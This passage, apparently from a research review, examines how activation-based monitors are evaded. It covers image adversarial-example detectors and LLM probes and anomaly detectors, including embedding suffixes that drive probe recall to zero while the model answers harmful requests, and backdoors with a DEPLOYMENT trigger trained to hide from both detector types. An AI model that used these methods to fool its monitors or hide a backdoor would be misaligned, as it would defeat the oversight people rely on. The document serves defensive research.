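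Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, ask when a filter on a model's outputs can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one. If the model can produce any finite string, such a perfect filter exists only when some algorithm can decide, for every string, whether it breaks the rule. No such algorithm exists for some rules about meaning or effect, such as an idealized ban on programs that do harm when run, and every filter for such a rule misjudges infinitely many strings. But the theorem sets no minimum on the average error, so a filter for such a rule could still be wrong on only one in a million outputs. Amer and colleagues recommend writing requirements as a tolerated error rate for a specified pattern of use and adversary.

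## Earlier experiments on image classifiers and what attackers had to change

Researchers proposed both kinds of detector for image classifiers in early 2017, and others had broken them by that summer. The threat was the adversarial example, an image altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the classifier mislabel it. Several groups tried to detect the alteration, often from the network's activations. Unlike a harmfulness probe, which is meant to detect harmful content, their detectors were meant to detect tampering.

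### Two detectors on hidden layers

In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) built a supervised detector. They froze a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, attached a small detector network to one of its middle layers, and trained the detector to tell original images from altered copies. On equal numbers of the two, it was more than 90% accurate against attacks that cut the classifier's accuracy below 10%. It also worked against attacks similar to or weaker than the one it was trained on, but less well against stronger ones.

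Metzen and colleagues then attacked their own detector, using an objective that rewarded both misclassification and a low detector score. At some weightings of the two goals, the detector did little better than guessing, and the classifier labelled fewer than 30% of images correctly. Training the detector against attacks that kept adapting to it raised its accuracy above 70% at every weighting. But a detector with 70% accuracy on a balanced test could still be useless at a 1% false-positive rate.

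Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, objected that such a detector learns only the attacks in its training data, which may be a small part of what attackers can do. Their alternative starts from normal images. It takes the activations φ(x) in the last hidden layer and measures how close they lie to those of training images with the same predicted label:

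K(x) = Σᵢ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

Each training image xᵢ contributes most when its activations are near those of x, and σ sets how quickly the contribution shrinks with distance. A low total marks x as unusual. Like the Gaussian anomaly detector, this kernel density estimate detects unusual activations, but it can fit a distribution of any shape.

Feinman and colleagues added an uncertainty score. They ran the network 50 times on each image with random units switched off, and measured how much the output varied. Each score could catch attacks that the other missed. For example, one attack on CIFAR-10 pushed images far past the classifier's decision boundary. Only 4% of those images had higher uncertainty than the originals, but 99% had lower density. A logistic regression on both scores reached an AUROC of 93% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 86% on CIFAR-10. The regression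 was trained on examples of attacks, so the combined detector was no longer purely an anomaly detector.

### Ten detectors against an attacker who knew about them

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers, including these. They first used a strong attack that was not designed to evade the detectors. Metzen and colleagues' detector, which had caught 99% of simpler attacks, caught 81% of the stronger ones and wrongly flagged 28% of normal images. The density estimate failed outright on CIFAR-10, because 80% of the altered images had a higher density than the originals. Feinman and colleagues had found a lower density for 92% of altered images, but they used a different network and a version of the attack that minimizes the number of altered pixels instead of the overall change. Whether adversarial images looked unusual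 therefore depended partly on the attack.

Carlini and Wagner then added each detector to the attack objective, and all ten detectors failed. They also checked how much more the attacker had to distort an image to evade each detector. They measured distortion as the straight-line distance between the original image and the altered one. Five detectors did not increase the distortion, three increased it a little, and two increased it only on simple datasets.

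| Detector | Dataset | Average distortion without detector | With detector | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised network on a hidden layer | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 34% |
| Kernel density estimate | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 | 86% |
| Uncertainty score | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 | 80% |

At a distortion of 3.81 on MNIST, people could begin to notice the changes. The altered CIFAR-10 images looked identical to the originals, even when attackers had to increase the distortion fivefold to evade the uncertainty score, which performed best on that dataset.

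The attacker did not need access to the exact detector either. When Carlini and Wagner trained a second copy of the supervised detector on different data, 84% of the images that fooled one copy also fooled the other, and 98% did if the attacker distorted the images 28% more. An attacker with only 5% of the training data evaded the density estimate with no extra distortion.

These results provide little direct evidence about evading two detectors at once, because Carlini and Wagner attacked each detector separately. None of their tests required one image to evade both the supervised network and the density estimate. They also attacked Feinman and colleagues' two scores separately, although Feinman and colleagues had proposed combining them.

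### One image against several detectors

A month later, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) ran the missing test in *Adversarial Example Defenses*. They combined Metzen and colleagues' network, the density estimate and a third detector, also supervised, and rejected an image if any of the three flagged it. Their attack still succeeded, with only slightly more distortion than it needed against the strongest detector alone. They also found that images built to fool one defence often fooled others, which would explain why adding detectors helped so little.

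This is the closest precedent for pairing a probe with an anomaly detector, and the defender did badly. It is weaker evidence wherever one component hardly works by itself, because the pair will then be about as strong as the other component alone. Carlini and Wagner found that the density estimate hardly works by itself on CIFAR-10.

He et al. also attacked feature squeezing, a defence that simplifies images in two ways, which its designers chose to complement each other. One reduces the number of colours, which removes small changes to many pixels, and the other smooths the image, which removes large changes to a few. The detector compares the classifier's outputs on the original and simplified images. On MNIST, reducing the colours to black and white raised the distortion the attacker needed from 1.38 to 3.86, while smoothing left it at about 1.3. The combined defence was not much stronger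 than colour reduction alone.

Carlini and Wagner had meanwhile found the other drawback of an OR rule, that it can reject many normal images. One of the ten detectors they tested was a chain of linear classifiers on successive layers, which rejected an image if any classifier did. When trained to catch a strong attack, the chain rejected 92% of normal images on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10.

### Why adding the goals together can fail

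An attacker facing a detector has at least two goals, and progress on one can undo progress on the other. Carlini and Wagner's first joint attack on the uncertainty score left 60% of the altered images detectable, which made the detector look fairly strong. After they rewrote the attack's objective, it succeeded 98% of the time.

Let u be the gradient of the misclassification loss, which is low when the classifier gives the label the attacker wants, and let v be the gradient of the detector's score. The usual joint objective adds the two with a weight λ on the detector, so each small step goes in the direction −(u + λv). The loss then falls in proportion to |u|² + λu·v, and the detector's score in proportion to λ|v|² + u·v. When the gradients point in partly opposite directions, u·v is negative, and both fall only if

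−u·v / |v|² < λ < |u|² / (−u·v)

In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, harm increases in the direction (0.96, 0.28) and the probe reads the first coordinate. The attacker wants more harm and a lower probe score, so u = (−0.96, −0.28), v = (1, 0) and u·v = −0.96. A step achieves both only if the weight is between 0.96 and about 1.04. A smaller weight raises the probe score, and a larger one reduces harm.

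In a neural network, the gradients also change at every step. If the detector's gradient became ten times longer, the workable range of weights would shift to between 0.096 and 0.104, and a weight of 1 would favor evading the detector at the expense of the harm. There may be no single weight that works throughout a search, even when some input meets both goals.

Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, call the usual symptom "perturbation waste". The attack uses up its limited pixel changes pushing the detector's score far below the threshold while the classifier still gives the right label, or fooling the classifier by a wide margin while the detector still flags the image. Their first remedy works at each step only on a goal that the image does not yet meet. Their second also removes the part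 of the step that lies along the other goal's gradient. In the two-dimensional example, a step towards harm would then change only the second coordinate, increasing harm without changing the probe score.

This protects the other goal only for small steps, since the gradient changes as the image changes. It also can't help when the two gradients are exactly opposite, because removing the shared part leaves no gradient to follow.

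Bryniarski and colleagues tried the two methods on four published, unbroken detectors. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier gave the wrong label they had chosen and the detector passed the image, with the detector's threshold set at a 5% false positive rate. Where they ran both methods, the table shows the better result. The small budget let each pixel change by about 1% of its range, and the larger budget by about 3%.

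| Detector | Success in the original evaluation | Small budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot: compares activations with those of planted weaknesses | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis: trained classifier on activations | at most 13% | 83% | 100% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency: compares two classifiers' outputs | at most 9% | 93% | 100% |
| Steganalysis: statistics of neighbouring pixels | 3% | 99% | 100% |

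Dense Layer Analysis is the defence most similar to a harmfulness probe. At the small budget, removing the shared part of the gradient made the attack on it less successful, with a success rate of 37% compared with 83% for the simpler method. Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the original steganalysis detector with a neural network trained on the same pixel statistics, so the steganalysis row tests the statistics more than the exact defence.

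Low attack success rates in a detector's original evaluation may therefore reflect a weak optimizer rather than a strong detector. Each of the four tests still involved only one detector. An attacker facing two detectors has three goals, and any two of them can conflict.

### Imitating normal activations

An attacker can try to reproduce what normal inputs look like inside the network, rather than lower a particular detector's score. *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) proposed a statistical test based on how the classifier's logits, its raw scores for each label, change when noise is added to the image. It reported that the test caught 99% of attacks on CIFAR-10 with a false positive rate under 1%.

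In *Are Odds Really Odd?*, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) trained a supervised detector on the same logits that the statistical test uses, then tested their attack against both. The attack made each altered image's logits, with and without noise, resemble the average for normal images of the target class, without targeting either detector's score. At 5% false positives and every noise level tested, the statistical test caught at most 2.2% of the altered images and the supervised detector at most 1.6%. The attack fooled the classifier more than 99% of the time. If these rates come from the same images, at least 95% of them fooled the classifier and both detectors at once.

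That was effectively joint evasion, but it was an easy case. Both detectors read the same few numbers, so an image that imitated those numbers left little for either to detect.

The attack a defender expects can also be the wrong one to test against. Roth and colleagues had suggested that an attacker would optimize the image to survive noise. In Hosseini and colleagues' experiments, the statistical test still caught 58% of such attacks at 1% false positives for one level of noise, but it caught none of the imitations. Retraining the supervised detector helped only against old attacks. After 25 rounds of training on fresh attacks, it caught 83% of the original imitations at 5% false positives, but only 2.9% of images optimized against its latest version.

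In *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022) extended imitation to whole layers of activations. They optimized a batch of images together so that the distribution of its activations matched that of normal images. They mainly targeted detectors that test a set of images at once, which helps the defender because small deviations add up.

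Matching one layer did not hide the attack from a detector on another. When the attack targeted the fifth layer of a CIFAR-10 network, a detector on that layer flagged only 3% of the sets of 100 images, but a detector on the fourteenth layer flagged all of them. When Kaya and colleagues targeted every layer, detection fell to between 0% and 3% at each layer, while 97% of the images still fooled the classifier. Reading several layers therefore makes the attacker's problem harder, but it did not stop this attack.

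The attack was harder to detect when fewer of its images fooled the classifier. Kaya and colleagues tested it with sets of 300 images against the detector they regarded as the strongest. The detector caught 20% of sets when 100% of images fooled the classifier, 6% when 97% did, and 0.3% when 58% did. The attack still left some trace, since the same detector caught 78% of sets once it had 1,000 attack images to learn from and another 1,000 to judge.

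The images also got past detectors that the attack had not targeted. When set to catch 95% of ordinary adversarial images, Feinman and colleagues' density estimate also flagged 40% of normal images. When set to catch 95% of the imitations, it flagged 95% of normal images, which is no better than chance. For a detector based on a mixture of Gaussians, the figure rose from 34% to 92%. Kaya and colleagues also used 300 images to train new classifiers to tell the imitations' activations from normal ones, but these detected at most 6% of sets. Matching the normal distribution therefore defeated supervised detection too in this experiment, as one would expect if the match was close enough. The attack transferred much less well to a second network of the same design, where 46% of the images fooled the classifier and detection at the best layer flagged 84% of the sets of 100.

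### What later work confirmed and revised

Even after testing against adaptive attacks became standard practice, researchers kept breaking new defences. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020) broke thirteen defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks, and found that no single strategy would have broken them all. Tramèr's reduction later gave a theoretical reason to distrust strong claims for detectors.

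Papers continued to recommend combining detectors after the evidence had stopped supporting it. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review, concluded that no robust detector existed but still recommended ensembles. *Unity is strength* (2021) combined three detectors because they caught different attacks, and predicted that the combination would be hard to fool, but left tests against adaptive attacks to future work. He and colleagues had already shown that catching different ordinary attacks is a poor predictor of how well combined detectors resist an attacker who knows about all of them.

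Some later results look better for the defender. In *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (2023), an adaptive attack got only 26% of previously detected images past a Mahalanobis detector and 17% past the paper's own detector. According to the paper, attacking the classifier and the detector together remained difficult, so conflicting gradients may partly explain these low rates. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) trains the detector itself against adaptive attacks, much as Metzen and colleagues did. New image detectors were still appearing by October 2026, and *GraphRectify* (2026) uses attacks aimed at the detector for its final evaluation.

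The best case for combining detectors comes from outside image recognition. *CITADEL* (2026) detects radio jamming in two stages whose gradients are nearly orthogonal. A small step toward evading one stage leaves the other almost unchanged, so the gradients don't conflict in the sense above. But an attacker who splits a step of fixed size equally between the two makes only about 71% of the progress on each that the full step would make on one. Fewer than 0.4% of attacks got past the second stage. However, a search that used no gradients evaded the system more often than the gradient attacks did, despite having less access, so testing with gradient attacks alone would have overstated the system's security.

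### From pixels to text

Much of this concerns optimization and should apply to any network. A detector's success against attackers who ignore it is weak evidence that it will catch attackers who try to evade it, and a joint attack may fail only because the attacker balanced the goals badly. This balancing problem has already appeared in language models, where Derya and Sunar warn that lowering a jailbreak detector's two scores together can cause "optimization interference".

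The distortion limits used for image attacks don't apply to jailbreak suffixes. An image attacker has to stay close to a particular photograph, so a detector that triples the necessary distortion is useful because people may notice the changes. A jailbreak suffix doesn't have to stay close to any original text, so a detector that only forces the attacker to change more of it may do no more than add computing time.

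Text is also harder to attack because tokens are discrete. An attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount in the direction the gradient gives, but can only swap a token for a different one, which makes the activations jump. The small steps in Bryniarski and colleagues' method therefore have no exact counterpart for tokens. Embedding suffixes are the closest match to the image experiments because they use continuous inputs, but an attacker needs access to the model's internals to use them.

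Image attacks and jailbreaks differ most in the output they must produce. An image attack succeeds when one label changes, even if the network has no coherent representation of the wrong object. A jailbroken model has to produce a harmful answer over perhaps hundreds of tokens, and its activations have to carry the information needed to write it. The image experiments show that attackers can hide tampering from both kinds of detector, but they can't show whether a model can carry out a harmful request while its activations look harmless and ordinary.

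## Attacks on continuous inputs: fooling the anomaly detector also fooled probes

Bailey and colleagues tested whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct could carry out harmful requests while its activations looked harmless and ordinary. They added an embedding suffix, made of optimized vectors instead of words, to each request.

### Data, monitors and grading

The benign data came from UltraChat, a large set of ordinary dialogues, and XSTest, a set of harmless questions that models often refuse by mistake. The model wrote the benign answers itself, and the researchers dropped the few questions it refused. The harmful requests and answers came from the Circuit Breakers dataset. The model normally refuses such requests, so the researchers fed it the dataset's answers and recorded its activations.

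Fitting the anomaly detector partly to XSTest, whose questions resemble dangerous ones, makes it treat some resemblance to harm as normal. This reduces false alarms, but it may also widen the accepted region in the directions a harmful prompt would use. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dodging Latent Space Detectors*, an interview with three of the researchers, one calls diverse data a "double edged sword". A detector fitted to a single example would let nothing dangerous through, but it would also flag every other request.

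The main experiment used six probes and one anomaly detector as monitors. The probes were mean-difference, logistic and MLP, each in an input-based and a generation-based version. The anomaly detector was Gaussian and read only the last token of the prompt, not the answer.

For each monitor, the researchers used part of the harmful data to optimize one universal suffix, a single block of vectors used with every request. They then tested it on held-out requests. Because the attacker could not tailor the suffix to the wording of any test request, a success means the suffix changed how the model handles harmful requests in general. StrongREJECT, the automated grader, judged whether the answers were harmful.

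### Ordinary jailbreaks as a baseline

When attackers did not try to evade the probes, the logistic and MLP probes caught 84% to 96% of successful jailbreaks on average. Some methods did better against the input-based versions. PAIR, for example, has another language model rewrite a request until the target complies, often by presenting it as fiction. The input-based logistic probe caught 64% of PAIR's successful jailbreaks, and the input-based MLP probe caught 83%. The generation-based versions of both caught more than 95%, presumably because a harmful answer looks much the same whether or not the request was disguised as a story.

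Bailey and colleagues report this baseline only for probes, so it doesn't show how many of the missed jailbreaks an anomaly detector would have caught. A defender who already has a good probe would want to know that number before adding an anomaly detector.

### Aiming at a monitor

The attacker's joint objective added the monitor's score to a behaviour term, which is low when the model is likely to give the harmful answer.

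The attacks often reduced the probes' recall from 100% to 0% while the model still gave harmful answers to about 90% of the requests. The Gaussian anomaly detector also failed when the attacker targeted it.

The attacker could also raise scores. In one demonstration, the suffix raised the monitor's scores in some places and lowered them in others so that, plotted by layer and token, they formed a QR code linking to the paper's website. Meanwhile, the model explained how to smuggle a bomb past airport security.

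An attacker who can use embedding suffixes usually has the model's weights, and the researchers point out in The Cognitive Revolution interview that anyone with the weights can run the model without a monitor. They also describe the attacks that brought recall to zero as "often pretty strong". The experiment is therefore most useful as a test of whether a model can behave harmfully while its activations look innocent. It is much weaker evidence about what someone typing into a chatbot could do, and suffixes made of real tokens were less effective.

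Bailey and colleagues computed their confidence intervals by resampling the data, so the intervals reflect how much the result depends on the particular test inputs, but not how much it depends on which suffix the search found. Each monitor faced only one universal suffix, and a second search against the same monitor might have found one with different side effects. This hardly matters for the main result, since one working suffix is enough to show that evasion is possible. It matters more for transfer, which is the effect of a suffix on monitors it was not optimized against.

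### Which attacks also fooled other monitors

Bailey and colleagues tested each of the seven suffixes against all seven monitors. The broad pattern was:

| Suffix optimized against | Input-based probes | Generation-based probes | Gaussian anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| An input-based probe | Fooled | Not fooled | Not fooled |
| A generation-based probe | Fooled | Fooled | Not fooled |
| The Gaussian anomaly detector | Fooled | Fooled much less | Fooled |

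A suffix optimized against a logistic probe also fooled MLP probes, so the MLP's ability to learn a nonlinear decision boundary gave little protection. This transfer between types of probe is the least surprising result, since both types learn from the same labelled examples and may well rely on similar features.

Suffixes aimed at generation-based probes also fooled input-based ones, but not vice versa. One plausible reason is that fooling a generation-based probe requires hiding the harm at every token of a long answer. Those tokens draw on the prompt's activations through attention, so the attacker may also have to hide the harm at the end of the prompt. An attacker targeting an input-based probe needs to hide it only at the last prompt token and can leave the answer looking harmful.

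In the last row, the suffix aimed at the Gaussian detector also fooled the input-based probes, although its objective had no term for any probe. An attacker facing a paired probe and Gaussian detector could therefore evade both by targeting only the Gaussian detector. Bailey and colleagues report the recalls separately and don't count joint evasions, but both recalls come from the same suffix, so low figures for both imply that most of the successful jailbreaks evaded both detectors.

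As a control, the researchers optimized a suffix only to jailbreak the model, and probes generally still caught it. So the probes failed on the other suffixes because those were optimized to look ordinary, not merely because embedding suffixes are strange inputs.

This is worse for the defender than a successful attack aimed at both detectors, because the attacker did not need the probe, its training data or even the knowledge that a probe was in use. An anomaly detector may also be easier to copy than a probe, because fitting one takes only benign text and the model's weights. In the image experiments, Carlini and Wagner's attacker evaded a density estimate using 5% of its training data. The attacker here had the defender's own detector, so this experiment did not test whether a copy would have worked as well.

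#### Pairing with a generation-based probe

In the same table, a defender does better by pairing the Gaussian anomaly detector with a generation-based probe, because no attack aimed at a single target reliably fooled both. The suffix aimed at the anomaly detector mostly failed to fool the generation-based probes, and the suffixes aimed at those probes failed to fool the anomaly detector.

That is encouraging, but the table doesn't include a suffix optimized against both. When He and colleagues ran the equivalent test on image detectors, the combination failed. The nearest test on language models is a backdoor experiment in which Bailey and colleagues trained against several detectors at once.

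The attack may also have transferred weakly to generation-based probes because the Gaussian detector read the last prompt token. The attacker therefore had no incentive to make the activations of the answer, which those probes read, look normal. Testing whether generation-based probes resist this kind of attack would require optimizing a suffix against an anomaly detector that also reads the answer.

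For defenders, Bailey and colleagues suggest reading the generated tokens at many layers.

### The proposed explanation and how to test it

Bailey and colleagues speculate that geometry explains the one-way transfer. An attack on a probe can push activations far from the benign ones, where an anomaly detector flags them. An attack on the anomaly detector has to move activations close to the benign ones, which also takes them across the probe's boundary to the harmless side.

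The main support for it is that it accounts for both halves of the asymmetry, and that similar transfer appeared in their backdoor experiments. But the sketch has two dimensions and the activations have 4,096, which weakens the argument considerably. Passing the anomaly detector does not force an activation to pass the probe. For a linear probe with weights w, let z be the probe's score, measured in benign standard deviations above the benign mean, and let D be the Mahalanobis distance before division by the number of dimensions. Then

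z = wᵀ(h − μ) / √(wᵀΣw) ≤ √((h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)) = D

An activation cannot be further out along the probe's direction than it is overall. If benign activations are Gaussian, the probe flags anything with z above 2.326, so the anomaly detector would have to reject every activation with a D² of 5.4 or more to guarantee that the probe would flag nothing it passes. The detector's 1% threshold is about 4,310. Because of dilution, an activation can be nearly 15 standard deviations out along the probe's direction and still pass the detector.

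So in this idealized case, the anomaly detector would accept many activations that the probe would flag, and something else must explain why fooling the detector also fooled the probe. One possible cause is overshoot. The attacker's objective rewards lowering the anomaly score even below the threshold, so the search may continue until it has removed most of the deviation that the probe reads. Such overshoot was unnecessary in the image experiments, but here it might be what fools the probe. Another possible cause is that most of what makes a harmful prompt unusual lies in the directions that the probe reads, in which case an attacker can't reduce the total deviation much without also reducing the harm signal.

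The paper plots activations from an experiment in which the attacker targeted only probes. The attacked activations appear inside the benign cluster, but the plot shows only the two directions in which the benign and harmful activations vary most. It would hide a deviation in the low-variance directions that count most towards Mahalanobis distance. This makes it hard to tell whether the attacked activations really were inside the cluster, which would contradict the sketch, since the sketch allows such attacks to end far away.

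Several experiments could settle the matter:

- Stop the attack on the anomaly detector as soon as it gets under the threshold. If the probes then catch the inputs again, overshoot explains the transfer.
- Split each activation's deviation from the benign mean into the part along the probe's direction and the rest. If the sketch is right, a suffix aimed at the probe should leave the rest large, and a suffix aimed at the anomaly detector should make both parts small.
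- Remove the probe's direction from the activations before fitting the anomaly detector. An attacker aiming at that detector would have no direct incentive to lower the probe's score, so if the probe still fails, the cause lies elsewhere.
- Repeat the search many times to see how often the transfer occurs.

The third experiment would also test a possible defence. An anomaly detector that ignores the direction the probe reads might overlap less with the probe, so an attacker would have to target both. This would not stop an attacker who did target both, and the detector would lose any evidence of unusualness in the direction it ignores.

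### Models trained to resist jailbreaks

Some defences change the model instead of adding a monitor. Circuit breakers train a model to scramble its activations when it encounters harmful content, so that it cannot produce a coherent answer. Latent adversarial training (LAT) trains a model to behave well even when its activations are disturbed. Either method might leave an attacker with fewer harmful activations to choose from. Bailey and colleagues repeated their experiment on two versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one trained with each method, and fitted new monitors to each.

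Bailey and colleagues first attacked the circuit-breaker model without trying to evade any monitor. Their universal suffix produced harmful answers to 95% of held-out requests, although the designers of circuit breakers had reported low success rates for embedding attacks. Bailey and colleagues attribute the difference to a more demanding behaviour term in their own attack's objective. The original evaluation seems to have used too weak an attack, as with image detectors.

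That suffix also fooled many of the probes, often reducing their recall to 0%, even though its objective didn't include them. The researchers think this happened because circuit breakers act as a detector built into the model. To get a coherent answer, a suffix has to keep the scrambling from starting by making the activations look harmless to that detector, which also fools external probes. The LAT model behaved similarly.

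The generation-based probes had higher recall, but their scores on the attacked inputs were much closer to the scores for benign inputs than to those for ordinary harmful text. A small further drop could have put many of these scores below the threshold, and recall at a single threshold does not measure how close they were to it.

The anomaly detector did much better on these models than on the standard one. Bailey and colleagues suggest that the extra training makes harmful activations more unusual, which is plausible for a method designed to scramble them. In the two-dimensional example, this would correspond to a higher harm threshold c, with harmful behaviour beginning further from the benign mean. Pairing the anomaly detector with the input-based probes would have helped here, because an attacker who ignored the monitors got past the probes by accident, and the detector would have caught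 many of those inputs.

Attacks that targeted a single monitor fooled every monitor tested, including the anomaly detector, with jailbreak rates above 75% on the circuit-breaker model and above 60% on the LAT model. On the circuit-breaker model, the rate was 95% when the attack had no monitor term, so evading a monitor lowered the attacker's success rate.

These results are weaker evidence of joint evasion than those for the standard model, because a separate suffix was used against each monitor and the paper reports no transfer results for attacks on either retrained model's anomaly detector. The suffix that fooled the anomaly detector probably also fooled the input-based probes, since even a suffix found without a monitor term had fooled them. But adding the anomaly term changes the search, so the new suffix could in principle have triggered the probes.

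### Retraining the probe or the model

The defender in these experiments trains a monitor once and does not update it. In the contest described in the geometry section, which lasted more than 70 rounds, the defender retrained an input-based probe after every attack.

The defender used two kinds of probe, an MLP and an ensemble. The ensemble gained a new mean-difference direction after each attack and scored an input by its greatest similarity to any of its directions. Both probes could detect all the earlier suffixes perfectly but missed the next one, so they didn't fail for lack of capacity. Against the ensemble, the jailbreak rate varied a lot from round to round and averaged around 50%, which the researchers attributed to searches that happened to fail. They also acknowledge that the attacker might run out of new activations in a much longer contest, although they saw no sign of it.

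The ensemble flags an input if any one of its dozens of detectors flags it. As more detectors are added, the defender has to keep raising the threshold to hold false alarms at 1%, which makes each detector less sensitive.

This contest did not include an anomaly detector, though one might have been most useful here. Suffixes aimed at probes did not fool the Gaussian detector in the transfer experiment. If the same was true of the suffixes in these 70 rounds, a fixed anomaly detector could have caught them, and the attacker would have had to find activations that were both ordinary and new to the probe. There may be far fewer of those, but the experiment doesn't show whether the attacker could still have found enough.

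Another option is to retrain the model and leave the probe alone. In obfuscated adversarial training, the defender repeatedly finds suffixes that fool a fixed logistic probe, then adjusts the model's weights so that the probe catches them. This made attacks much more expensive:

| Model | Time to find a suffix, on one GPU | Jailbreak rate | Probe recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | About 10 minutes | 95% | 0% |
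| After obfuscated adversarial training | About 10 hours | 35% | 0% |

The 60-fold increase in the compute an attack needs and the lower jailbreak rate are both real improvements. But a determined attacker can easily run one GPU for ten hours, and the researchers expect that a longer search would have succeeded more often. They tried this only with a logistic probe.

### What evasion costs the attacker

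A 90% jailbreak rate may overstate how useful these attacks are. StrongREJECT can recognize a harmful answer, but models can easily score high on it, so it is not a sensitive test of whether hiding the activations made the answer worse. An answer can have plainly harmful intent and still contain mistakes that would make it useless.

To measure quality, Bailey and colleagues switched to a task with answers they could check. They asked a smaller model, Gemma-2-2b, to write database queries in SQL, and trained four monitors to detect when it was writing SQL. Two were logistic and MLP probes on activations. The other two used sparse autoencoders, which represent each activation as a combination of a few features drawn from a large set. The attacker's goal was to get correct queries without triggering the monitor.

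Embedding suffixes again reduced recall to nearly zero, and almost all of the outputs still contained SQL. But when the researchers ran the queries on a test database, the answers were wrong more often. Accuracy fell as the attacker tried to evade monitors on more of the model's 26 layers. For all four monitors, the 95% intervals for the correlation between the number of layers and accuracy lay between −0.92 and −0.57. The decline was therefore consistent, though correlations don't measure its size.

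Reading more layers clearly raised recall for only one of the four monitors, the logistic probe on sparse-autoencoder features. The attacker could usually still evade the others, but evading them across more layers made the model's code worse. If the same holds for harmful tasks that require skill, such as writing working malware, a monitor could reduce the damage even when it raises no alarm. Requests for simple instructions would be less affected because they take little skill to answer.

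The failed search for near-orthogonal activations, mentioned in the geometry section, suggests another limit on these attacks. Two unrelated prompts have activations with a cosine similarity of about 0.3. When a suffix made the activations that different from the originals, the model's output was mostly incoherent. The researchers describe this result as tentative, and a better search might have moved the activations further while keeping the output coherent. Still, it fits the SQL result. The attacker can move activations a long way relative to a detector's boundary, but the model can't perform its task without much of their usual structure.

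The final version of the paper emphasises these limits more. The February 2025 abstract describes activations as "highly malleable" and calls this a fundamental challenge to defences that read them. In the abstract of the version presented at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, Bailey and colleagues call their results "nuanced". They still report recall falling from 100% to 0% with a 90% jailbreak rate, but add that some probe architectures are more robust than others. They also call the loss of performance on SQL the "obfuscation tax" and suggest ways to partly fix the defences' weakness.

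The tax could be an argument for pairing if it is larger when an attacker has to evade both detectors than when they have to evade either alone. The February 2025 experiments cannot confirm this, because none of the four SQL monitors was an anomaly detector. The transfer results give some reason to doubt it, at least for input-based probes. If a suffix that fools the anomaly detector already fools the probe, adding the probe does not increase the tax.

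## Attackers who can retrain the model: backdoors hidden from both detectors

Bailey and colleagues ran an attack that targeted a probe and an anomaly detector together, which none of the suffixes in the transfer experiment did. They changed the model's weights instead of its input, planting a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. The attacker could be someone who fine-tunes an open model and republishes it.

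An attacker who can retrain the model is much stronger than one who can only write inputs. A suffix can only produce activations that the existing weights allow, whereas retraining can change which activations lead to a harmful answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a single optimized prompt can fool both detectors. It is still the clearest test of attacking both types of detector at once, because the attack objective included both and the model itself had to give harmful answers.

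### Detectors fitted after the attack

The model was again Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the trigger was a fixed string containing the word DEPLOYMENT. The model was supposed to answer harmful requests when the trigger was present and keep refusing them otherwise.

After the attacker has finished training, the defender fits new detectors to the altered model's activations. The defender trains the anomaly detectors on clean text and the probes on labelled harmful and benign text, without any examples of the trigger. The attacker therefore can't train against the detectors the defender will use. Bailey and colleagues instead had the attacker train stand-in detectors, updating them as the model changed, while training the model to lower their scores on triggered inputs. They also penalized changes to the model's activations on clean text, since large changes would have made the stand-ins a poor approximation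 of the defender's detectors.

The table compares an ordinary backdoored model with two others, one trained to evade anomaly detectors alone and one trained to evade both anomaly detectors and probes. A false trigger is a harmful output on a clean input.

| Training objective | Backdoor success | False triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor only | 95.5% | 0.64% |
| Backdoor, hidden from anomaly detectors | 96.2% | 0.64% |
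| Backdoor, hidden from anomaly detectors and probes | 94.9% | 0.96% |

Hiding the backdoor barely changed the model's behaviour. The percentages would fit a test set of about 313 inputs, which would make the rise in false triggers a single input. But the researchers restricted the attacker to training settings that kept task performance close to the ordinary backdoor's, so any conflict between hiding and task performance would have shown up as poorer hiding.

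However, the model trained against both types of detector did evade them. Its training targeted a Gaussian detector on the last prompt token, and a VAE and linear probes on the answer. The model evaded newly fitted versions of all of these, as well as MLP probes that its training had not targeted. Bailey and colleagues again report each detector separately, but they ran every detector on the same triggered inputs, so the earlier bounds apply. For example, if a probe and an anomaly detector each caught 5% of these inputs, at least 85% would have produced a harmful answer and passed both.

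### What hiding from anomaly detectors left exposed

The model trained only against anomaly detectors also evaded input-based probes, the same side effect as in the suffix experiment. Generation-based probes still caught many of its answers, but the paper is inconsistent about how many. Its appendix describes "partial" hiding from these probes, while its summary of the backdoor experiments reports that the evasion did not transfer to them.

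This partly answers a question that the suffix experiment left open, because the only anomaly detector there read the prompt. Here one of the targeted anomaly detectors, the VAE, read the answer, and generation-based probes still worked fairly well. Bailey and colleagues suspect that a better anomaly detector on the answer would have led to more transfer. That is plausible, because VAEs can give high likelihoods to unusual data, so this one may not have forced the model to hide much.

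Pairing an anomaly detector with a generation-based probe would therefore have given a defender some protection against an attacker who ignored the probe, but this protection disappeared when the attacker included probes in the training objective.

#### Why fooling one probe was not enough

The attacker first trained the model against a single logistic regression probe, but a probe fitted to different data could still detect the backdoor. Bailey and colleagues explain that this happened because the direction separating harmful from benign text varies slightly between datasets.

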